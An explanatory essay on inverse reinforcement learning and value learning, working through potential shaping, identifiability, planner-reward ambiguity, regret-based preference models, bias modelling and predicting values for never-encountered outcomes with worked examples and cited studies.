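Ravi likes to spend his free time in the park. Each hour he is either at home or in the park, and he can stay where he is or walk to the other place. An hour in the park is worth 1 to him, an hour at home is worth 0, and the walk in either direction is worth −1. He discounts later hours by a factor γ of 0.9.

Now give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward function to

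r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the state that follows, and E takes an average if the action could lead to more than one state. Researchers call this change potential shaping. In effect, Ravi receives the discounted potential of the place he is going to and gives up the potential of the place he is in. If home has a potential of 0 and the park has a potential of 10, the two reward functions are:

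| | Stay at home | Walk to the park | Stay in the park | Walk home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| r′ | 0 | 8 | 0 | −11 |

The first function describes a man who enjoys the park and puts up with the walk. The second describes a man who loves walking to the park, gets nothing from being there and hates to leave.

The functions r and r′ predict the same behaviour. Suppose Ravi is already in the park. Under r, staying there for good has a return of 10, while walking home and coming straight back has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Under r′, the returns are 0 and −3.8. The return from staying is 3.8 higher in both cases, so with β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that he will stay 98% of the time under either function.

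The same holds for any potential, because what Ravi gains on entering a state cancels with what he gives up an hour later. Only the potential of his starting state is left. The value of every plan from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the differences between plans don't change.

According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity for people who choose in this noisy way. Their result assumes that the observer knows the discount factor, the amount of noise and the effects of each action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the ambiguity is harmless if the AI acts in the environment where it learned, because every function that fits the behaviour then ranks all possible plans in the same order. If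 the algorithm instead assumes that people always choose the best action, the functions that fit the behaviour agree only on which plans are best.

### The locked gate

Suppose the council locks the park, so that Ravi just ends up back home when he sets out for it. Under r, he loses a point each time he sets out and gains nothing, so he should stay at home. Under r′, he still gets 8 points each time, so an AI that had learned r′ would send him to the locked gate every hour.

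The AI could avoid this mistake by attaching the potential to Ravi's actual arrival in the park, since he no longer arrives. But it could still make a mistake by planning with a different discount factor. If it had learned a function in which the park has a potential of 100, walking there would be worth 89, each hour in the park would be worth −9, and leaving would be worth −101. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the park and staying there has a return of 89 − 81 = 8, the same as under r. With a factor of 0.91, the return is 89 − 91 = −2, so the AI would keep Ravi at home. Under his real reward function, the higher discount factor makes the park more attractive.

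In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the square above that one or the square below it. Suppose one reward function gives 3 points for landing directly to the right and nothing for the other two squares. Another takes away 3 points for landing directly to the right and gives 3 for each of the others. Trying to go right earns 1 point on average under both. If both functions reverse their signs for moves to the left, they imply the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent always lands where it intends to, going right earns more under the first function and going left earns more under the second.

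One remedy is to watch the person in several environments. If the AI sees Ravi stay at home when the gate is locked, it can rule out r′.

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state in advance, which Kang calls an anchor. In John Rust's study of bus engines, for example, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher takes as known. If the AI knows that staying at home is worth 0 to Ravi and that walking home is worth −1, both potentials have to be zero, and only r is left. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is fair for predicting behaviour in the same environment, but an AI that acts elsewhere needs the anchor to be true. If its designers had assumed that staying at home and staying in the park were both worth 0, the AI would have learned r′, the function that sends Ravi to the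 locked gate.

Adversarial IRL is a machine learning method designed to separate the part of an action's appeal that is reward from the part that is potential. Kang shows that it succeeds only under strict conditions, including that rewards depend on the state alone and that each action's outcome is certain. Ravi's dislike of walking violates the first condition because it makes his reward depend on his action as well as the state.

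### Values and planners

So far, we have assumed that the AI knows how Ravi's values lead to his actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) is the policy that the person actually follows. The paper assumes that the AI already knows this policy perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

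Every evening, Ravi sets an alarm for six so that he can go for a run. Every morning, he turns it off and goes back to sleep. Most people would say that he wants to run and lacks willpower at six in the morning. But three other explanations fit equally well:

- Ravi wants nothing. His reward is zero whatever he does, and his planner would produce the same routine for any reward function.
- Ravi wants exactly what he does. He gets 1 point for setting the alarm in the evening, 1 point for turning it off in the morning and nothing for any alternative. His planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
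- Ravi wants to avoid everything he does. He loses 1 point for each of these actions and nothing for the alternatives, but his planner perversely picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations make the same predictions but would lead an AI to treat him very differently. Under the first, nothing the AI did would matter to him. Under the second, it should help him keep setting alarms and turning them off. Under the third, it should stop him from doing either.

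Any reward function fits, because there is always some planner that turns it into Ravi's routine. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the AI adopts, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it could lose in the worst possible case. For example, if Ravi loves one of two possible futures and hates the other, but the AI has no evidence about which is which, it might pick the one he hates. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the difference in value between them on average, and it can't do better for both possibilities at once.

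### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation.

Running the planner on the reward function reproduces Ravi's routine for any explanation that fits, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the routine. Suppose that description takes 10,000 characters. Each of the three odd explanations contains it plus a short instruction, such as to follow the routine whatever the reward, or to give a point for following it. If each instruction takes 100 characters, all three explanations are close to the minimum length, and preferring simple explanations won't exclude them.

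We can also reverse all of Ravi's values in the common-sense explanation and add an instruction for the planner to reverse them back before it plans. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, but under it Ravi hates running and plans as if he loved it. It is only a few characters longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the common-sense explanation is longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would need many such details. Behaviour also doesn't show what counts as a bias. People disagree about which answers to the Allais choices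 are rational, and a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This part of the argument is plausible but unproved, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. The result about opposite values doesn't depend on it.

Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the common-sense explanation is "0" and the program for every other explanation is enormously long. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same explanation differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little space. This leaves a gap in the theorem, but the gap offers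 little help, because we would already need to know the right explanation of Ravi to design a language that favours it.

People nevertheless work out each other's values all the time, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, such as which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

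Asking Ravi what he wants still requires such an assumption, because talking is also behaviour, and a perverse planner would make him say the opposite of what he means. We would have to assume that people usually tell the truth about their values, and even then their answers can change with the order of the questions.

An assumption that rules out the perverse Ravi is easy to accept, but it is much harder to decide whether Ravi shows what he values when he sets the alarm in the evening or when he turns it off in the morning. Thoughtful people could disagree about this even if they knew everything he had ever done. Armstrong later tried to choose such assumptions openly, in his plan to build a utility function from people's inner comparisons.

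### How wrong a model can be

Boltzmann rationality provides one possible normative assumption, that people tend to do what is best for them. But nobody follows the formula exactly, so it matters how far a person can depart from it before the algorithm learns the wrong values.

Skalse and Abate found that the answer depends on what the AI needs to learn. If it only needs the best plan, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality is safe exactly when the person takes every available action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often, even if the probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann formula. If the AI needs to rank all plans correctly, it can safely be wrong only about β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Similarly, in the version of the model where people value variety in their own behaviour, the AI can safely be wrong only about how much they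 value it. The assumption that people always choose the best action isn't robust to any error.

Suppose a canteen offers curry, soup and a sandwich, which are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Ravi. He takes the curry 60% of the time. Otherwise he is distracted and takes whatever is nearest, so he ends up with the soup and the sandwich 20% of the time each. With β = 1, the algorithm infers that curry is better than the others by the logarithm of 60/20, or about 1.1, and that soup and the sandwich are equally good. An AI would correctly bring him curry, but if the curry ran out, it might bring him the sandwich, which he can't stand.

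His alarm fails even the weaker test, at least if he really values running, because the best choice at six would be to get up and he never does.

Errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are more worrying. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, however small the error, there are cases in which the learned function is about as far from the true one as if the two were unrelated. A year earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they had presumed that if the discount factor and the effects of actions were almost right, the learned values would be too. The cause is potential shaping, which also allowed a change in the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 to keep Ravi at home.

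These are worst-case results, so they cover every mathematically possible reward function, including one in which leaving a park loses 101 points. An algorithm that favoured simpler functions might never consider the worst cases. For example, Skalse and Abate note that an error in the discount factor may be harmless if only one event carries a reward. They also proved that tiny errors in recording a person's behaviour can produce large errors in the learned values, but their proof relies on cases where the person is almost indifferent to everything.

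Experimental results are more hopeful. According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Improving the models is therefore worthwhile, even though a nearly correct model is not guaranteed to be good enough in general.

### Rewards received or decisions made

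Models can also be wrong about how people make comparisons. Researchers often train robots by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. The usual algorithm assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

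regret = V*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the return that an ideal decision-maker would get from a given state onwards.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching its destination. In two clips, it starts five steps away and takes two steps, towards the destination in the first and away from it in the second. The total reward is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. The robot ends the first clip three steps away, so the clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. It ends the second seven steps away, so that clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people follow the Boltzmann formula with regret in place of lost reward, they will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

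Knox and colleagues also describe a car that speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it by the end of the clip, and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car gets the higher total reward, because only the second has hit anything yet.

Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of behaviour in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted the answers better than total reward did. The reward functions they learned using regret also led to behaviour that better matched people's preferences. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function whose best policies are the right ones. Comparisons based on total reward may not be enough, for example if people answer without noise or if each clip shows only one step.

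*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm is designed as if they add up rewards. The algorithm then learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. This is potential shaping again, with V* as the potential. In Ravi's case, V* is 8 at home and 10 in the park, so walking to the park gets −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 0 and staying at home gets 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8. Choosing the action with the higher number works while the park is open, but an AI that relied on these numbers would still send him there after the council locks the gate.

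The regret model also has weaknesses. It assumes that people recognise good decisions, but a beginner at chess might prefer the clip in which a player captures a queen and walks into checkmate. It also assumes that people disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even when the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the total reward model remains attractive because it makes learning simpler. It also reports that the main method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences can be derived from either model, so the choice between them may matter less for language models than for robots.

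### Building mistakes into the model

One response to people's systematic mistakes is to describe them. Ravi's trouble with the alarm, for example, fits a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of v that is d hours away feels worth

v / (1 + kd),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, another hour in bed at six is worth 6 to Ravi, and the satisfaction of having run is worth 10 at seven. At ten the evening before, the hour in bed feels worth 6/9, or about 0.67, and the run feels worth 10/10 = 1, so he sets the alarm. At six, the hour in bed feels worth 6 and the run 10/2 = 5, so he turns it off.

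Most IRL algorithms assume a fixed discount factor per hour, under which Ravi would never change his mind as the morning approached, so they would have to treat either his evening choices or his morning choices as random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans and colleagues showed that the usual model, which treats mistakes as random, can fail when people keep repeating the same mistake. The method Evans and colleagues developed infers people's preferences together with specific biases, including hyperbolic discounting and failing to plan far enough ahead. An AI using this method could work out that Ravi values the run more than the extra sleep, and suggest that he put the alarm on the other side of the room.

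However, this approach relies on the normative assumption that the undiscounted values of 10 and 6 are the ones that count. It also requires researchers to know each bias in advance, and psychologists have described hundreds.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. One method is to observe people on tasks where their goals are known, learn how they plan, and use that to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. For instance, researchers could pay Ravi to solve puzzles and see how far ahead he thinks. The other is to start with a model of a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit his behaviour. The first method assumes that Ravi plans the same way when solving puzzles as when half asleep, and the second assumes that he is not too far from rational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work as a promising first attempt. According to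 Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases involves significant practical difficulties.

A third proposal, resource rationality, treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and brainpower. If a customer could save £15 on average by comparing one more insurance policy, but values the time it would take at £20, she is right to stop looking. An algorithm that assumed she had compared every policy would wrongly infer that she liked her expensive one. Similarly, Skalse and Abate point out that someone who might miss a connection may choose a direct train even if a perfect planner would take a slightly faster route with several changes.

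In principle, this could tell an AI which planners are likely before it sees any behaviour. For example, a planner that always does the opposite of what the person wants would be unlikely, because it would waste the person's brainpower. But Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. To explain biases that serve no purpose today, researchers might have to show that they were useful in the environments where people's ancestors lived. That would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for, and they don't. Researchers would also need independent evidence of how much effort thinking takes, because if they could choose the amount freely, they could make almost any behaviour look rational.

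### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's choices but not the resulting rewards. In one example, the user of a film recommendation system tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best.

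In the first case, the viewer, Ines, is a "no-regret" learner, so the average reward she misses by not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as Ines by assuming that her favourite genre is whichever one she watched last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 point more in total than she does. In problems with several states, the observer copies her last action in each state and loses at most 1 extra point per state.

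But the observer can't learn much else about her tastes. Suppose Ines watches only thrillers. She may love them and hate everything else, or she may like every genre equally. In either case, she loses nothing by watching only thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average error about the rewards will shrink, however long it observes. Knowing only her favourite genre would be of little use when no thrillers were available.

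In the second case, Ines follows the Boltzmann formula based on her current estimate of how much she likes each genre, and her estimates become accurate over time. Because she still occasionally chooses other genres, the observer can infer how much she likes them by counting how often she has watched each genre and working backwards from the formula. Suppose she values thrillers 1 unit more than comedies and β = 1. She splits her choices evenly for the first 20 evenings, before she knows her tastes, and then picks thrillers 73% of the time. The expected counts give a difference of about 0.89 after 200 evenings and about 0.99 after 2,000, because the early evenings become a smaller share of the total.

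Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the observer's error for this kind of learner. If Ines's own estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. They only conjecture similar guarantees for other ways of measuring the error. The method requires the observer to know β, and it is least accurate for options that Ines rarely chooses, because a small error in estimating how often she chooses them produces a large error in the estimated reward.

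The authors concede that the Boltzmann learner doesn't capture people's limited ability to think, since her estimates must eventually become perfectly accurate. In problems with several states, their bound applies to the total value of an action, including the value of what it leads to, so an AI couldn't use it to work out whether Ravi enjoys the walk or the park. The bound also applies only after the learner has tried every option at least once, so it doesn't cover a genre Ines has never watched.

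## How a person would value outcomes they have never considered

Ines has never watched a silent film, so nobody can tell from her viewing record how much she would like one. Most of a person's values are like this. Another example is de Font-Reaulx's wish not to have a scorpion in his bedroom. He calls the task of predicting all of a person's values from the few they show the value generalisation problem.

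Some values would never show in behaviour, however long someone watched. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of caring about the happiness of people one will never affect. Suppose Ines's utility is the quality of her own life plus w times the happiness of a fisherman in Chile whom she will never hear of. Nothing she can do affects him, so the second term adds the same amount to the utility of each of her options. She would make the same choices if w were 1, 0 or even −1. She also doesn't need to think about him to choose well, because only the differences between her options matter to the choice.

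An AI that could affect the fisherman would need to know w. De Font-Reaulx points out that the problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable. A program that picks the next song only has to know how its user values songs. A system that could change 20 features of a town, each with two options, could produce about a million combinations, and the residents have lived in very few of them. A powerful system could also cause things that have never happened anywhere, such as new kinds of catastrophe, and mistakes about these could do the most harm.

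### Inferring values from other values

People often predict values that others have never expressed. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. Having never observed the cousin around scorpions, he infers this from the assumption that the cousin cares about his health, which a scorpion would threaten.

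The cousin values a scorpion-free bedroom instrumentally, meaning for what it leads to or prevents. A person values other things intrinsically, meaning for their own sake. In an example De Font-Reaulx borrows from Hume, a man exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but can't give any further reason for hating pain. An AI that knew a person's intrinsic values and her beliefs about causes could work out many of her other values.

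De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for this:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of the outcome o, and x₁, x₂ and so on are other outcomes that o makes more or less likely. The impact of o on one of them is the expected value if o happens minus the expected value if it doesn't:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)].

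The symbol ¬ means "not", and P(x|o) is the probability that the person gives to x if o happens.

Take Miriam's vaccination again, but ignore her sore arm. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 40% without the vaccine and 10% with it. Being vaccinated has no intrinsic value to her, so its value is

[−10 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9] − [−10 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6] = −1 + 4 = 3.

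In reinforcement learning, the value function would assign the same expected return to being vaccinated with a perfect vaccine whether or not Miriam had been immune before, because she would avoid the flu either way. De Font-Reaulx's formula instead gives 4 if she wasn't immune and 0 if she was, because it counts only the difference the vaccine makes.

The probabilities also have to reflect causes. People who have just bought tissues are more likely than others to have the flu, but giving Miriam a box of tissues wouldn't make her ill. De Font-Reaulx therefore calculates the probabilities as if someone had intervened to bring about o, without changing anything that normally causes it.

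A person's existing desires can explain how she would value many outcomes without precedent. A woman who wants her children to be healthy and well fed has a reason to fear any disaster that would leave them ill or hungry, including one that nobody has imagined. An AI wouldn't need to have seen her react to a disaster to predict her fear.

### Testing the formula

The formula doesn't specify r(o), so an AI would still have to learn a person's intrinsic values in some other way. If Ines cares about the fisherman for his own sake, his happiness doesn't affect anything else she wants, and the AI can't use the formula to find w. It would have to guess w from how she treats people she does meet.

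De Font-Reaulx lists the preservation of the tiger and the proof of Fermat's last theorem among the things people value. He says that human values have a rational structure and so are not irreducibly complex, contrary to widespread belief. This structure lets an AI derive some values from others, but it doesn't guarantee that the list of intrinsic values is short. For example, someone may want tigers to survive even if tigers never affect her life.

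An AI can also go wrong when it infers an intrinsic value from an instrumental one. If Miriam got a flu vaccine only to protect her grandmother, she wouldn't bother with it after her grandmother moved abroad. But an AI that saw her get vaccinated might conclude that she wanted to avoid the flu herself.

The formula uses the person's own beliefs, and she may have none about an outcome she has never considered. Suppose a supermarket could stock a new sweetener that Miriam has never heard of and that causes kidney damage in one user in ten. If she tried it without knowing the risk, she would notice only that it tasted good. If kidney damage is worth −100 to her, using the real risk lowers the sweetener's value by 10 points. In the smoker example, the AI had to choose between the smoker's beliefs and more accurate ones. Miriam has no beliefs about the sweetener, so the AI has a stronger case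 for using its own beliefs, but if those are wrong, it will misjudge the sweetener's value to her.

The formula can also count the same difference more than once in a chain of causes. Suppose Miriam will get vaccinated if she has a clinic appointment, and won't otherwise. The appointment should be worth 3 to her because its only effect is to cut her risk of flu from 40% to 10%. But if we use the formula for both possibilities, being vaccinated is worth 3 and not being vaccinated is worth −3, so the appointment is worth 3 − (−3) = 6. A bus ticket that she needed to get to the appointment would then be worth 12. We can avoid this by setting the value of not being vaccinated to zero, so that the difference counts only once.

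Valuing a new outcome is harder when its effects interact. Schwarz, in *Blumberg and Hawthorne on weakening desire*, discusses the similar idea that someone wants a thing if the worlds with it are better on average, by her standards, than the worlds without it. He notes that on this account, she can want each of two things without wanting both together.

Suppose Bill is giving a party, and Ann and Carol can't stand each other. The party is 5 points better if only one of them comes than if neither does, and 10 points worse if both come. Bill thinks each has a 10% chance of coming, whatever the other does. If Ann comes, he expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points, and if she doesn't, he expects 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so her coming is worth 3 to him. The same is true of Carol. An AI is considering sending an invitation that would bring both. The invitation raises each woman's chance of coming by 90 percentage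 points, so adding the two impacts gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.4. The AI would therefore send it, even though the party is 10 points worse with both women there than with neither.

The AI could treat "Ann and Carol both come" as an outcome with its own value, but then it would need values for a huge number of combinations, which was the original problem. Disasters often combine harms that make each other worse. A town can cope with losing its hospital or its electricity much more easily than with losing both. So the formula should predict that people would dislike a new disaster, but it may badly underestimate how much.

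### Predicting from other people's preferences

An AI could also predict a person's values from what similar people like. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that Spotify does this well with bands its users haven't heard. He doubts the method would work everywhere, because many situations are too personal for other people's reactions to be a good guide, and because nobody has reacted to events that have never happened.

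Surveys about products that don't exist yet provide a partial test. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) used an old Swiss survey in which travellers chose between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground train. They asked a language model how much a given traveller would pay to save an hour, and how much more the traveller would pay for an ordinary train than for Swissmetro if both took the same time. Suppose the answers for a commuter are 30 francs and zero. If Swissmetro saves her 40 minutes and costs 15 francs more, it is worth 20 − 15 = 5 francs more to her than the train. This resembles de Font-Reaulx's approach, because most of the value of the new train comes from things she already cares about.

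Given a short profile of each traveller, the method correctly predicted 62.5% of choices, compared with 35% for guessing. A statistical model fitted to other travellers' answers to the same survey predicted 70.3%. AutoElicit, an earlier method that also uses a language model, reached 69.3% without any survey answers. These are good results for a train that nobody had ridden, although the survey is public and the language model's training data may have included its findings. Across seven sets of choices, Arcanjo and colleagues estimated that their method was about as useful as surveying 6 to 40 people. Most of that benefit came from the language model's information about the type of choice, not from the profiles.

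Researchers have had trouble predicting what makes one person's answers differ from another's. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins, which are language models that use detailed information about a person to answer as that person would. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers then put new questions to both, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies, and compared the twins with versions of the model that had less information:

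| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy measures how close the predicted answers are to the real ones on average, as a share of the scale. A model can score well by predicting a typical answer for everyone. Correlation measures how well the model predicts who will answer higher or lower than others, and even the full twins did this poorly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reported a similar result for personality questionnaires, where models with a low average error often stayed close to what is typical of the population.

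*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an earlier study. Models built from two-hour interviews matched people's answers to a general survey 72.8% of the time, while the people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Peng and colleagues point out that without access to the data, it is hard to tell how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which reanalysed a public set of twins, likewise notes that its results don't show that twins would work for genuinely new topics.

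Sometimes even a person's own description of her tastes is little help. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* cites a 2017 speed-dating study in which romantic desire depended mostly on the particular pair. What people had said about themselves before the dates couldn't predict this pair-specific part of desire.

### Patients who can no longer say

Doctors face the value generalisation problem when an unconscious patient has left no instructions. Relatives usually have to say what the patient would have wanted, and they are often wrong. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 67% of the time on average, and another in which they were right 63% of the time. In the second study, those who had listened to the patient discuss her values did better. This supports de Font-Reaulx's idea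 that knowing some of a person's values helps to predict others.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose training a language model on a patient's writings and records to predict that patient's preferences. They report that other researchers built a similar prototype, using somewhat different methods, that was up to 70.6% accurate. Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never recovers, so researchers test these systems on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases.

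Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to using a model to predict a patient's wishes from her messages. If the messages show what she would have wanted, her family can read them directly, along with their date and context. If they don't, the model relies on what is typical of other people while sounding like her. Marchegiani would rather have an AI find the patient's relevant statements and leave the decision to her family and doctors.

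An AI that convincingly imitates a patient could still be wrong about what she would want, but her views on related matters can provide some evidence. For example, she may never have mentioned ventilators but have written often about her fear of depending on others. Somebody still has to work out what that fear implies about a ventilator. An AI might help by setting out the reasoning, which the family could then check against what they know of her.

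### Deep values and surface features

To reason from someone's values, an AI first has to identify the values behind their choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. A healthcare assistant should recommend other doctors who explain things well, but it might instead recommend family doctors who don't.

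The benchmark deliberately makes a user's values coincide with preferences about style. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. In each, the user might prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The model's deep value generalisation rate is the share of its predictions that follow the value rather than the style.

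The average rate for nine models was 0.30, while choosing at random would give 0.50. Every model scored below 0.50, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 0.25, apparently because they wrote more about the surface features. Telling them to go by the deeper value raised the rate to only 0.33.

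These results show that the models favoured surface features, but they don't show that the predictions were wrong, because the user is invented and both explanations fit the earlier choices perfectly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same kind of ambiguity in training. A system trained on an engineer's correct labels for computer code may learn either to find errors or to predict how the engineer would label the code. These two goals lead to different labels only when the code has errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

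The benchmark also has no human score for comparison. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told people which value the user preferred, they predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. Language models also did well when told which values the options represented. But the researchers didn't ask people to work out the value from the user's choices, which was the hard part for the models. Someone who had seen the user choose the formal agent all 40 times might reasonably conclude that the user liked formality.

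The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can reason from one value to another, as de Font-Reaulx does about the scorpion. The features it pairs, such as formality and avoiding harm, always occur together, whereas a real person would sometimes reveal what she cared about by choosing an informal agent that avoids harm. The nine models tested include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. No results for newer models appear to have been published, so the rate of 0.30 may no longer be typical.

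Another approach is to tell the AI which values to look for. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of values for a given setting. Its algorithms learn how well each action serves each value and how much weight an agent gives to each value. Knowing the weights separately should make it easier to predict the agent's choices when conditions change. The method can't discover a value that isn't on the list, and so far the researchers have tested it only in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing routes on a road network based on Shanghai's.

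### Preferences that form when someone asks

All these methods assume that the person already has a value for the AI to predict. Lichtenstein and Slovic's evidence that people construct their preferences when asked comes from experiments on gambling. In 1971 they offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- A safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- A long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

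A safe bet and a long shot had almost the same average winnings, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people preferred to play the safe bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people often set a higher price on the long shot. A utility function fitted to their choices would rank the safe bet higher, while one fitted to their prices would rank the long shot higher. A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, so the long shot's $16 prize has more influence.

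The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were flawed. In 1979 they ran their own with stricter controls and found the same reversals.

Tan and colleagues accept that people construct their preferences, and think this makes it more important to learn the reasons and values that people construct them from. If someone judges films by how artistic they are, an AI that knows this can predict her opinion of a new film before she has formed one.

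This is a good reply when a person's reasons mostly favor the same answer. The two bets are almost equally good, so a small change in the question can reverse the answer, but no wording is likely to make people welcome a scorpion. New outcomes with large advantages and large drawbacks are harder, such as a drug that doubles a person's lifespan but makes her infertile. An AI could ask about the drug in several ways. If the answers disagreed, that would be evidence that the person had no settled preference. The AI shouldn't then pick the wording that gave the answer it expected.

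### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know in advance how they would value some experiences. Many people decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) argues that a choice made this way isn't rational, whether the person chooses to have a child or not, because people who have never been parents can't imagine being one well enough to give it a value, so they can't compare it with the alternative.

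In an overview of the debate, Villiger explains that such an experience can teach people something they couldn't have learned without it and can radically alter their point of view.

In response to the first difficulty, *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that people can learn part of what a new experience is like from similar ones, which often lets them judge how likely they are to find it good or bad. Suppose a woman who has looked after her nieces thinks there is a 70% chance that being a parent would be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5. She can then calculate an expected value of 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 without knowing which number is right.

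In the discussion *Transformative experiences* (2015), Paul answers that looking after nieces doesn't prepare someone for the most important part. Becoming attached to one's own child changes what one wants, in ways that depend partly on the child. This makes the woman's probabilities less reliable, but it doesn't show that she can't have any. An AI might improve on them by learning how thousands of similar parents felt.

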